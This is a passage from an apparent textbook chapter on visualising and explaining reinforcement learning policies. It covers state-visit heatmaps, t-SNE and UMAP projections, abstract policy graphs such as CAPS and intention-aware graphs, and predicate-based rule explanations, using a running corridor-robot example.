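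When the state includes a position, the usual plot is a heatmap. It colours each place by the share of time the agent spends there, and an arrow shows the most common action. For the corridor robot, a heatmap would have one strip for each battery level:

| Battery | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | → 33.8% | → 27.0% | → 21.6% |
| Low | run over | ← 12.2% | ← 5.4% |

The battery level determines every choice the robot makes. Many people would draw only one strip because the corridor has only one dimension, but this would combine visits made at different battery levels. In cell 2, the robot moves right 0.8 times per run and left 0.36 times, so the combined plot would show it moving right on 69% of visits. In cell 3, the figure would be 80%. A viewer would probably conclude that the robot is undecided or acts partly at random.

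Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) encountered the same problem in *Graying the black box*, on a grid where an agent had to fetch a ball and return to its starting point. They described the agent's state by two coordinates and a marker for whether it had reached the ball. The outward and return routes overlap on a map of the grid, so grouping states by position mixes the two. The researchers drew the return route as a mirror image beside the outward one, replacing the coordinate $x$ with $2L - x$, where $L$ is the width of the maze. The routes no longer overlapped, and the groups matched the agent's skills.

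The log can show that a plot is missing a feature. If the logged probabilities of the chosen actions are close to 1 but the plot shows a mixture of actions, the plot must be combining states that the policy treats differently. The analyst can then split the data by each remaining feature and measure how well it predicts the action. For the corridor robot, predicting the action from the cell alone is correct on 82.4% of steps, no better than always guessing "right", while predicting it from the battery level alone is correct on every step.

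### Bars, bins and colour scales

Arrows become hard to read when an agent has many actions or acts at random. A bar chart of action frequencies for each state, or group of states, is then clearer. A single chart for the entire policy is easy to make but gives little information. In the corridor, it would show 82% right and 18% left, but not what determines the direction.

Counting visits requires dividing continuous features, such as speed or distance, into bins, and wide bins can create false indecision, just as a missing feature can. Suppose a car brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 7 metres away. If one bin covers 5 to 10 metres and visits are spread evenly across it, the plot will show the car braking 40% of the time. Narrow bins avoid this but soon leave too little data in each. Four features with ten bins each make 10,000 combinations, so a recording of 10,000 steps would average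 one visit per combination. Kanervisto and colleagues used ten bins per feature and got stable results on tasks with few features. On a simulated two-legged walker with 24 features, the method used up 64 GB of memory.

Continuous actions need bins too, because their average can be an action the policy never takes. If a car steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle on half its runs and 20 degrees right on the others, the average is 0, and an arrow showing that average would point straight at the obstacle. A histogram of steering angles shows a peak on each side.

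The colour scale also affects what viewers notice. An agent may visit its starting area 100,000 times and a dangerous corner ten times. On a linear scale, the corner looks the same as places the agent never went. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in visits changes the colour by the same amount, so the corner shows up clearly. But viewers may then overestimate how often the agent goes there, so the colour bar needs to show actual counts. Zero has no logarithm, so unvisited places need their own colour.

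### What gets lost when the order is dropped

All of these plots pool steps from different times, so they don't show the order in which the steps happened. For example, if one sorting robot strictly alternates between a left and a right bin and another chooses by coin flip, both bar charts show 50% left and 50% right. Yet the coin-flipping robot has only a 1 in 512 chance of alternating through ten parts in a row.

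Laroche and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. For practically any agent with a memory, there is a policy without memory that has the same state-action distribution, and therefore the same expected return. Their example has a single state and two actions, one of which ends the run. We can picture a machine that stamps a part three times and then releases it, where the state does not include the number of stamps so far. Stamping makes up three quarters of its actions. Dividing the counts, as above, gives a policy that stamps with probability 0.75 at every step, and its runs also last four steps on average. But this policy releases a quarter of the parts unstamped and stamps only about 11% of them exactly three times. For agents with a memory, the recovered probabilities also depend on the discount. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the probability of stamping would be 0.93.

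Making a separate plot for each time step keeps some of the order. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines occupancy per step, as the probability $q_h(s,a)$ of a state and action at step $h$. If the alternating robot always starts on the left, its plots will switch between 100% left and 100% right, but if it picks its first side at random, every plot will show 50% again. Counting pairs of successive actions distinguishes the two robots in both cases, because the alternating robot never repeats an action and the coin-flipping robot does so half the time.

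*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019), an early visual tool for game-playing agents, displayed entire action sequences. It was built for deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the $Q$-value of each action, and concentrated on Atari games with simple movements. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. The tool coded each action and reward as a digit and let the analyst search 25,000 steps with text patterns. The analyst could find long moves to the left by searching for at least 30 "left" codes in a row, or a hesitating paddle by searching for five or more switches between right and left, with or without pauses. The rewards 1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7, separated by zeros, show the ball breaking through one row after another.

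These searches showed that the agent sometimes got stuck in a repeating cycle of movements, a fault that pooled counts would not have revealed. Wang and colleagues then changed the training so that the agent took a random action when such a pattern appeared, instead of at random times. Over ten repetitions of 25,000 steps, the agent averaged 4,899 points with 503 random actions. When it took random actions at a fixed rate of 2%, it took almost as many, 492, but averaged only 3,781 points.

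An analyst also needs to see the situation that a point on a plot represents. In *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (2020), moving the cursor along a chart of actions over time shows the game image for each step.

### Comparing two agents

To compare two agents, we can subtract one agent's shares from the other's in each state and colour the result on a scale with white at zero. Both recordings need the same bins and the same starting states. Suppose that a second corridor robot always moves right, whatever its battery level. The share of steps in cell 2 with a low battery falls from 12.2% to 6.7%, and in cell 3 it rises from 5.4% to 12.0%. The other three shares change by less than half a point. Half the sum of the absolute differences,

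$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s |p_1(s) - p_2(s)|,$$

is 6.6%. That looks like a small difference between a robot that delivers 64% of its loads and one that delivers all of them. If we count state-action pairs instead of states, the figure is 18.7%, because the two robots act differently whenever the battery is low.

Kanervisto and colleagues nevertheless recommend comparing agents by the states they visit, and argue that comparing actions misleads in three situations. First, two agents may act identically except at a doorway, where one enters a new room and the other stays behind. Second, when an environment is so random that actions hardly matter, two agents can choose differently and still end up in the same places. Third, two agents' actions may differ only in states that neither can reach. Weighting states by how often the agents visit them solves the third problem, which arises because the usual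 comparison weights all states equally. The first two are good reasons to look at states as well as actions.

Their own method uses bell-shaped clumps instead of bins. It fits the clumps to the pooled states of all the agents, then moves each clump's centre towards the states that one agent visited. The list of adjusted centres describes that agent, and the distance between two lists measures how differently two agents behave. A clump moves a fraction $n/(n+16)$ of the way, where $n$ is roughly the number of the agent's states that belong to it. With 16 states it moves halfway, and with four only a fifth, so a few chance visits have little effect. In five simulated control tasks, the method gave steadier distances from small numbers of runs than a single bell curve or a neural network trained to tell the agents apart. Like a heatmap, it ignores the order of the states.

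### PolicyExplainer: several plots in one interface

No single plot answers every question, so some tools link several together. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, designed an interface called PolicyExplainer for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. It has eight panels:

| Panel | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Action summary | Bars for how often the policy takes each action |
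| Reward summary | Bars for how often the agent receives each reward |
| Policy summary | A map with one dot per state, coloured by action, with similar states close together |
| State and value overview | States in order of how critical they are, with a label for their value |
| State details | One line per selected state, crossing a vertical axis for each feature |
| Trajectory | The chain of states and actions from a selected state to the goal |
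| Policy details | A row of boxes for each state, one per action, coloured by Q-value |
| Explanation | A flow diagram that answers the user's question |

A user typically begins with the overview, which ranks states by their largest Q-value minus their average Q-value, as Huang and colleagues did to find critical states. Selecting a few states fills the panels for state and policy details. The user can then click a state's chosen action to ask why the agent takes it, drag from that action to another to ask why the agent doesn't take the other one, or click an action's icon to ask when the agent takes that action.

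The answers come from a decision tree that Mishra and colleagues trained to copy the policy. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on features. For a "why" question, the interface lists the tests that lead to the current state's action. For "why not", it finds the nearest state in which the agent would take the other action and shows both sets of conditions. For "when", it shows the three branches that contain the most states with the action in question. The tree for the corridor robot would need only one test, whether the battery is high.

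In one example, a robot has to bring two boxes to a goal. It has room for both but has learned to carry one at a time. A user who follows its path in the trajectory panel sees it pass the second box while it still has room. The Q-value for picking up the box is only slightly lower than the one for moving on. When the user asks when the robot picks up boxes, the answer is that it does so only when carrying nothing. Without that answer, a user might have to watch many runs to find the pattern.

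The interface needs features that people can read, so it doesn't work directly on camera images. Its trees matched the policy in at least 99% of cases because the researchers had every state available and deliberately fitted the trees as closely as they could. When states are continuous, the interface keeps only a selection of important ones. It measures an explanation's coverage by counting states, which gives 60% for the corridor rule "when the battery is high, move right", although the rule applies to 82% of the robot's steps. Mishra and colleagues tested the interface with students and HIV researchers.

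### Projecting many features onto a page

When states have dozens of features, there are too many combinations to draw a heatmap for each. Projection methods place each state as a dot on a two-dimensional plot, keeping similar states close together where possible. The analyst then colours the dots by action, value or a named feature.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of these methods. Its first axis is the direction in which the recorded states vary most, and its second is the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Each axis is a weighted sum of features, so an analyst can tell what it represents from the weights. But the features that vary most aren't always the ones that most affect the policy's actions. If position runs from 0 to 100 metres and battery level is 0 or 1, the first axis will be almost entirely position,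 and the battery will have very little influence on the plot. Rescaling the features first reduces this problem.

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, concentrates on neighbours. It first converts the distances between states $x_i$ and $x_j$ into probabilities of being neighbours,

$$p_{j\mid i} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

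and averages the two directions to get $p_{ij}$. It does the same for the dots $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the page, with a formula that falls off more slowly, $q_{ij} \propto (1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$. It then moves the dots around to make the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as possible. The slower fall-off keeps the dots from crowding together in the middle.

These formulas make much of what is visible in a t-SNE plot meaningless. The algorithm sets each $\sigma_i$ so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. This stretches dense groups and shrinks sparse ones, so the area of a cluster does not show how varied its states are. The number of dots does have meaning, because it is the number of recorded steps. Gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because $p_{ij}$ is practically zero for two distant states whether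 they are 50 or 500 apart. The axes and the orientation mean nothing, and a different random start can rearrange the map. With a low perplexity, even random data can appear to form clusters.

UMAP links each state to its nearest neighbours and arranges the network on the page so that linked states stay close. It often preserves more of the overall layout than t-SNE, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them need the same caution.

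The caption of a t-SNE plot should list the plot's settings so that others can reproduce it. *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares training methods by t-SNE plots of the states their agents visit, lists a perplexity of 50 and the random seed. The paper also links good final rewards to "dense state-visiting" in these plots, but a t-SNE plot is poor evidence of density. Counts in the original state space would be safer.

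### How Zahavy and colleagues read their clusters

Zahavy and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to explain an agent from such a map. They recorded 120,000 game states for each of three Atari games played by deep Q-networks. They projected the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer rather than the game image, using PCA to reduce these to 50 and then t-SNE. Their maps therefore show which situations the network represents similarly, which may not be the ones an observer would call similar. They coloured the dots by hand-picked features, such as the position of the ball, and clicked on dots to see the game in that state.

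In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the bricks, and it left these clusters only when the tunnel was finished. In four others, the tunnel was open and the agent was trying to keep the ball above the bricks. One of these four came from a bug in the game that sometimes let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. Colouring the map by time showed that the agent was weak at clearing the last few bricks, as it kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced around without hitting any.

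The agent looked less capable in Seaquest, where the player has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for air. The clusters differed mainly in oxygen level and in whether the agent had picked up a diver, but the agent never explored the bottom of the screen or collected more than two divers. It scored around 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. In Pac-Man, the clusters suggested that the agent collected the four bonus items in a fixed order. The researchers checked this with a histogram of when it collected each one, which was sensible because the histogram did not depend on the projection.

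### Testing whether a cluster is real

An analyst who sees a cluster should first repeat the projection with several random seeds and perplexities, and drop any cluster that doesn't appear consistently. Counting how many runs contribute to the cluster also helps, because successive steps resemble each other and a single run can form a cluster by itself. The analyst should then look for an original feature that differs inside and outside the cluster, and check whether the difference holds in new runs.

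For games, averaging the images in a cluster is a quick way to check what the cluster shows. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) uses the average image to find the player's position and the ball's direction. If the agent moved from a cluster to many others, that cluster's average image tended to be blurred, a sign that the cluster mixed several situations.

Zahavy and colleagues also compared their clusters with 10,000 random groupings. They scored each grouping on four criteria, including how often the agent moved between clusters and how well the grouping predicted the value of a state. None of the random groupings beat theirs. This rules out pure chance, but it is a fairly easy test, because almost any grouping of similar states will keep successive steps together, whereas a random one scatters them. Cutting each run into stretches of equal length would make a tougher comparison, because those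 groups also keep successive steps together.

### Putting several agents on one map

Maps of different agents are comparable only if they use the same input and projection. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that there is no clear way to add another agent to a map of one network's internal activity. It therefore builds its maps from the contents of the game console's memory, which have the same format for every agent playing the game.

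Kanervisto and colleagues made t-SNE plots in which each dot was an entire policy. They compared roughly 30,000 policies saved at different stages of training. Policies from evolutionary methods, which change policies at random and keep the good ones, covered wide areas. Policies from PPO, which limits how much each update can change a policy, formed thin trails. Areas in a t-SNE plot prove little, but the researchers had better evidence for the trails, because policies moved further when they loosened PPO's limit, as measured by a distance calculated without the plot.

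In *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) plot all their agents' states on a single UMAP projection, which they found generally gave better results than PCA or t-SNE. They designed the tool to be more general than DQNViz, which they describe as limited to one-dimensional movement and a fixed set of actions. *VISITOR* joins the successive states of each run with lines. One view merges nearly identical states and bundles the lines between them to highlight where runs split or rejoin. Another maps the changes from one state to the next, together with the action.

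Eight experts tried the tool in two rounds. The six in the first round found the projection difficult and sometimes overwhelming, and relied mostly on a chart of rewards over time. Even after a detailed explanation, most of them only partly understood how positions in the projection related to situations in the game. Metz and colleagues then added simpler views, and the four people in the second round rated the one with merged states 5.5 out of 7 on average. If specialists struggle with a projection alone, other readers will need at least named clusters and example images.

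Saulières treats visual analysis tools like these as the smallest of four families of methods for explaining whole policies. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a more recent tool, in which people rank videos of entire behaviour sequences instead of single images. The tool uses their judgements to train the agent.

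## Drawing the policy as a graph of grouped states

Distribution plots don't show the order of events, but a graph shows some of it. Each node is an abstract state, which is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one group to the next. The two sorting robots in the previous section had identical bar charts, but their graphs differ. If we draw one node for each bin, the alternating robot has an arrow from left to right and another back, each with probability 1, while the coin-flipping robot has four arrows, each with probability 0.5.

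The arrows depend on the environment as well as the policy. The same policy would give the corridor robot a different graph if its battery were better. Saulières distinguishes methods that replace the decision problem with a readable model from methods that replace the policy with one. A graph of grouped states partly does both.

### How Topin and Veloso build the graph

Topin and Veloso call their version an Abstract Policy Graph. Their algorithm takes recorded transitions, discards those that the current policy would not make, and sorts the rest into one initial group per action. Within each group, it then searches for features that affect $V$, the average return. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar futures, so the agent probably treats them alike. Any other measure of similarity would also work, but a trained agent usually comes with an estimate of $V$.

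For a feature $f$ that is either 0 or 1, the importance within a group $c$ is

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of $V$ in those states. Ignoring the sign, the algorithm finds the largest importance in any group and splits that group on that feature. The feature is now constant in both halves, so its importance there is zero. The splitting continues until no importance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Features with more than two values have to be converted into yes-or-no features first.

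In the corridor, sorting by action gives a right-moving group of the three high-battery states and a left-moving group of the two low-battery states. The battery is constant within each group, so it has no further importance. Cell 3 makes up 26% of the steps in the right-moving group. $V$ is 1 there and averages 0.71 in the other two cells, so the importance of "in cell 3" is 0.29 × √(0.26 × 0.74), or about 0.13. The importance of "in cell 1" is slightly lower, at 0.12. $V$ is 0 in both left-moving states, so the algorithm never splits them. With a threshold of 0.15, we keep two groups. With 0.1 we get three, because cell 3 becomes a separate group, and with 0.05 we get four.

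Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in $Q$ between the best and second-best actions. They interpret the importance as the expected change in value when the feature switches, but it is at most half that change, because the square root is never more than 0.5. For rare features, it is a much smaller fraction. A feature that is present in 1% of a group's states and lowers their value by 0.5 has an importance of only 0.05, so a rare emergency can stay hidden in a large group.

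The last step is to count. If 30 of a group's 100 transitions lead to another group, the arrow between them gets 0.3. Transitions that finish a run lead to a special end node. In the worst case, the running time is proportional to

$$|F|^2 \times n,$$

for $|F|$ features and $n$ transitions. Each split fixes one feature, so a transition goes through at most $|F|$ rounds of splitting, and each round has to examine every feature.

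Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing task. The agent has to make one particular item, but some items require others, and making an item usually uses up its ingredients. The state lists the items the agent has. In an example with eight items, one node contained all the states in which the agent had items 2 and 3. In those states, the agent made item 1, the goal, which requires exactly those two items.

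With 15 items there are 32,768 states. The algorithm received transitions from only some of them, then identified which features mattered to the agent in a given state. It was right over 93% of the time when it received transitions from 10% of the unfinished states, and 98.7% of the time with 80%. As the task grew from 32 states to about 1.07 billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items.

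These conditions were favourable because the features were all yes-or-no, the task had clear dependencies, and the researchers calculated the policy and its values by a standard exact method instead of training a neural network. A network's estimates of $V$ contain errors, which would put some states in the wrong groups.

### What the corridor graph gets right and wrong

Grouping the corridor states by action alone gives this graph:

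| From | To high | To low | Delivered | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |

These numbers follow from the expected visits in the previous section. The robot makes 2.44 moves per run with a high battery, and 0.64 of them end in delivery, which gives 0.64/2.44 = 0.26.

The robot leaves the "high" group either by delivering or by running low, so the graph puts the chance of a delivery at 0.26/(0.26 + 0.15), or 0.64 when calculated from the unrounded values, which is correct. In general, if the transitions come from fresh runs of the finished policy, the graph reproduces the average number of visits to each group and the chance of each ending.

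The timing is wrong, though. The graph gives the robot a 26% chance of delivering on its first move, which is impossible because cell 4 is three moves away. It also gives a 13% chance of a delivery after the third move, but every delivery happens on the third.

Both errors come from the Markov assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. The chance that the next move delivers the load is 0% in cells 1 and 2 and 100% in cell 3. The graph replaces these chances with their average, as if the robot landed in a random high-battery cell at every step. Making cell 3 a separate group rules out a delivery on the first move but leaves a 36% chance of one on the second. The graph gives exact delivery times only when each of the three high-battery cells has its own node.

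Topin and Veloso tested this assumption by predicting the agent's actions several steps ahead. In PrereqWorld without randomness, the predictions were consistently correct. With randomness, they got gradually worse the further ahead they went, and the researchers consider the assumption reasonable. The corridor example suggests that such a graph is suited to estimating totals over a whole run but may mislead about a particular step.

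### CAPS: attaching sentences to the nodes

To use a graph, people must first find the node that matches what they see. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a sentence to each node. The method needs fewer than 500 recorded steps and a list of yes-or-no conditions from the user, such as "at the bottom" or "moving left slowly".

CAPS groups states with CLTree, a clustering method that scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The branches that hold mostly real points become the groups. Cutting the tree at different heights gives coarser or finer graphs, and CAPS chooses the height $l$ that minimises

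$$\zeta(C_l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \alpha\,|C_l|,$$

where $C_l$ is the set of groups at that height. The first term compares each group's average value with the value implied by its arrows, and grows when the arrows mislead. (The published formula for the implied value leaves out the reward from the step itself, so anyone rebuilding the method should check this.) The second term is the average entropy of the actions in each group, which is high when a group mixes different actions. The third adds a penalty of $\alpha$ for every group.

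CAPS includes a condition in a node's sentence if it holds in more than a set share of the group's states. Hayes and Shah's earlier method required the condition to hold in all of them, so a single exception could exclude it. For one group of states in a pole-balancing task, that method produced no description. CAPS described the same group as a standing pole and a cart moving left or right, which isn't very informative either. CAPS writes the sentences after forming the groups, so a poor list of conditions harms the descriptions but doesn't affect the graph.

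The main example is Mountain Car, in which a car is too weak to drive straight up the right side of a valley and has to rock back and forth first. In the CAPS graph, the agent mixes its three actions (accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting) at the bottom of the valley. High on the left slope, it nearly always coasts and lets gravity pull it down. CAPS marks that group as critical because its average entropy is among the lowest 10%. As with the plots, only the logged action probabilities would show whether the agent acts randomly at the bottom or the mixture comes from grouping states with different speeds.

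McCalmone and colleagues showed online workers one image of the car and asked them to find the matching node and then predict the next action. They compared CAPS with two other graphs: an unlabelled one made with Topin and Veloso's method, and one with pictures instead of sentences, made with the method of Zahavy and colleagues.

| Graph | Responses | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
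| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Unlabelled | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| With pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but those figures come from only the 20 slowest responses for each graph. Random guessing among three actions would be right a third of the time, so the people without a graph must have had a wrong idea of what the car would do. Most of them probably expected it to head straight for the goal. Only one person in 39 found the right node in the unlabelled graph. The study is good evidence that descriptions help people find the right node, but it doesn't show that CAPS forms better groups, because nobody saw the other graphs with sentences attached. In a separate test of about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks, CAPS graphs matched the agents' actions about as often as the other two kinds,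 or more often, except in one simple grid.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends CAPS to answer "what if" questions. The program forces the agent to take a different action in a critical group, lets the policy continue, and reports how many steps the agent needs to finish and how likely it is to fail. A neural network trained on about 100,000 samples estimates the chance of failure, so this part needs far more data than the graph itself.

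Students rated their confidence before and after using the tool. Among the 44 who answered about Mountain Car, confidence rose for 48% and fell for 18%. For a simpler grid task, with 51 students, it rose for 29% and fell for 20%. The abstract's figure of 68.2% matches neither result. Nearly all the students could read the agent's next action off the graph, but they answered that question before they asked any "what if" questions, and there was no comparison group. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the extension improved their understanding.

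### Adding the agent's memory

The graphs so far group states or observations, which is not enough for an agent that also relies on memory. For the stamping machine of the previous section, a graph that leaves out the number of stamps already made has a single node with a 0.75 chance of stamping again. A graph that includes the count has four nodes in a row and no uncertainty.

In *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023) trained agents whose memory is always in one of a few numbered states. They recorded 10,000 rollouts, counted the transitions between observation-memory pairs, and removed the pairs the agent never reached.

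In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. The agent can listen for a penalty of 0.01, but it hears the tiger on the wrong side 15% of the time. The graph showed that the agent opens a door after hearing the tiger behind the other door at least twice in a row. This caution makes sense because the reward is 0.1 and the penalty for meeting the tiger is 1. Opening a door after one report would lose 0.065 on average, while opening it after two matching reports would gain about 0.067.

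In the other task, the agent sees at its starting point whether the reward is on the left or the right and has to remember this until the path divides. The graph showed that when the reward was on the right, the agent wasted a step before setting off.

This method goes beyond observing the agent's behaviour by reading its memory, and it needs an agent built with a few separate memory states. Most networks with memory store it as a long list of continuous numbers, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their approach becomes difficult for such networks.

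### Labelling the graph with intentions

A node's description tells us what situation the agent is in, but people often want to know what the agent is working towards. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, let a person propose goals and then test them against the graph. They call each proposal a desire $d$ and define it by a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that fulfils it there. The "intention" $I_d(s)$ is the probability that the agent, starting from $s$, will sooner or later take that action in one of those states. Outside $S_d$ it is the average over the possible next states,

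$$I_d(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, I_d(s'),$$

so the algorithm starts from $S_d$ and works backwards along the arrows.

For the corridor robot, we can define the desire to deliver as moving right in cell 3. The intention to deliver is then 0.64, 0.80 and 1 in the three high-battery states and 0 in the others, the same as $V$, because only deliveries earn a reward. The user sets a threshold for attributing an intention to the robot. At 0.5, we attribute the intention to deliver on 82% of steps, and the robot goes on to deliver in 79% of those cases. At 0.7, we attribute it on 49% of steps, and the robot delivers in 89% of those cases. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. In the two-node graph, we can't define this desire because no node stands for cell 3.

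Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, and built each graph from 1,500 recorded runs. They proposed three desires: starting a soup, adding onions to it and delivering it. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it in 91% of cases. In another kitchen, the agents that specialised in deliveries had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they spent most of the game apparently idle. Both how often an agent has an intention and how reliably it fulfils it need to be measured, because an agent that acted at random also fulfilled its intentions reliably, but in states that came up less than 0.1% of the time.

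Periods when the agent has no attributed intention can be as useful as the labelled ones. In one run, an agent had no attributed intention from about step 200 to step 280. It had two finished soups and waited a long time for its partner to offer a plate. Later it got stuck holding a soup with an onion on the counter in front of it, a situation that did not appear in the recordings used to build the graph.

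In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, described with eleven features. They defined some desires to represent undesirable behaviour, such as driving on at medium or high speed with pedestrians ahead, so that an auditor can look for it. The dataset did not include the colour of traffic lights, so they treated every light as red, and a car that correctly drives through a green light counts as failing to stop. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) has since begun to extract the priorities of agents that pursue several goals.

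"Intention" is a strong word for a probability calculated from counts. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) itself warns that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, and that some agents may have no explicit intentions. At the start of each run, the corridor robot has a 64% chance of delivering, whether or not anything in its network represents a delivery.

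### How many groups to draw

A graph with too few nodes merges situations in which the agent behaves differently. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured the effect by having an imitation agent choose actions with the probabilities in the graph. In one Overcooked kitchen, two agents work in separate areas and pass items over a counter. The original pair averaged 108 points. When the graph left out the partner's location, the imitation scored zero, and adding what the partner was holding did not help. Adding the location brought the score back to about 108. The entropy of the actions in the graph hardly changed (1.70 and 1.65 bits), so measuring entropy alone would not have revealed the problem. But scores varied a great deal, and in some other kitchens the extra detail made little difference.

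Choosing groups by their average entropy can also produce the wrong ones. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward for going up when a light is green and a penalty for going up when it is red. The light is green 5% of the time and otherwise red or yellow about equally often. The agent goes up on green, left on yellow, and in any direction but up on red. A graph with two nodes can group red with yellow and leave green alone, or group yellow with green and leave red alone. The second graph has the lower average entropy, but it hides the agent's decision to go up on green, which is the only one that earns a reward.

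Too many nodes make the arrows' probabilities less reliable and the graph harder to read. If 500 steps are spread over ten groups, each group has about 50 steps, and an estimated probability of 0.5 has a standard error of at least 7 percentage points. With 100 groups, each has about five steps, and the error rises to 22 points. McCalmon and colleagues note that Abstract Policy Graphs can quickly become too large when the policy is random or the environment is big. They tested CAPS graphs of several sizes on people and found that the size chosen by their formula gave the best balance between readers' accuracy and low entropy.

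It is usually best to start with a small graph and split a group when its actions are mixed or its predictions don't match the recordings. Rare states with high stakes should have their own nodes even if they barely change the averages. For the corridor, this gives one node for each cell when the battery is high and a single node for all low-battery states. The delivery times are then exact, and only the number of steps the robot takes to get home is still approximate.

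## Writing rules in sentences from named conditions

A sentence attached to a graph node describes one group of states. Someone who wants to know when the corridor robot turns back would have to find every node with a left move and work out what those nodes have in common. The rule "the robot moves left when its battery is low" answers the question directly. We can build such rules from *predicates*, tests on a state with plain-language names such as "the battery is low". The simplest predicates are true or false, while others have several levels, such as low, medium and high.

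### From a question to a sentence

Researchers still build on the system that Hayes and Shah presented in 2017. It needs recordings of the controller, a list of predicates and a name for each action, and it answers a question in four steps:

1. Match the question to a stock pattern: "when", "what" or "why not".
2. Find the relevant states. For a "when" question, these are the states in which the agent took the action.
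3. Look for the fewest combinations of predicates that cover all the relevant states and none of the others.
4. Put the names of those predicates into a stock sentence, with "and" inside a combination and "or" between combinations.

The third step uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. It writes each state as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per predicate. If two relevant rows differ in only one digit, that predicate doesn't affect whether they are relevant, so the algorithm merges the rows and replaces the digit with a dash. It continues until no more rows can be merged, then picks the smallest set of merged rows that covers every relevant state.

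Suppose we ask the corridor robot "When do you go right?" and supply three predicates. The recordings contain five states:

| State | Battery is high | In cell 1 | In cell 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, high | 1 | 1 | 0 | right |
| Cell 2, high | 1 | 0 | 0 | right |
| Cell 3, high | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Cell 2, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| Cell 3, low | 0 | 0 | 1 | left |

The relevant rows are 110, 100 and 101. The first two merge into 1–0, which means "the battery is high and I am not in cell 3". The last two merge into 10–, which means "the battery is high and I am not in cell 1". 1–0 and 10– don't merge, so the answer would be the correct but absurd "when the battery is high and I am not in cell 3, or the battery is high and I am not in cell 1".

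The row 111 allows a simpler formula. In this row, the robot is in cell 1 and cell 3 at once, which is impossible, so it doesn't matter which action the formula gives for it. Engineers call this a don't-care term, and the algorithm may include it wherever that shortens the formula. Including it here merges all four rows that begin with 1 into 1––, which doesn't depend on position, so the sentence becomes "I go right when the battery is high."

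We can also treat states that are possible but missing from the recordings as don't-care terms, but this is riskier. If further training had taught the robot to finish its delivery from cell 3 with a low battery, a set of ten runs would miss that state 17% of the time. When it did, the shortest answer to "When do you go left?" would still be "when the battery is low", which would be wrong in the one state where training had changed the robot's behaviour.

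We can answer a "what" question without simplification by looking up the states that meet the condition and listing the actions. The list can get long, so *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) keeps only the actions relevant to the condition and reports the most frequent. The shorter answer can leave out something important. For example, the answer for the corridor robot in cell 2 would be that it goes right, although it goes left on 31% of its visits.

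A "why not" answer gives the part of the action's rule that the current state does not satisfy. If the answer is that the battery was not high, but the person asking has just charged it, the fault is probably in the sensor, not the policy. Hayes and Shah presented this kind of fault diagnosis by non-experts as one of the system's main uses. They demonstrated the system on three types of controller: hand-written conditional logic, reinforcement learning with values stored in a table, and deep reinforcement learning.

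*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the three question types to teams whose agents act independently. Each agent sees only its surroundings, and without a shared clock the recordings don't always show which of two tasks came first. If task B could have come before or after task C, the answer lists B as a task that "may" be needed for C.

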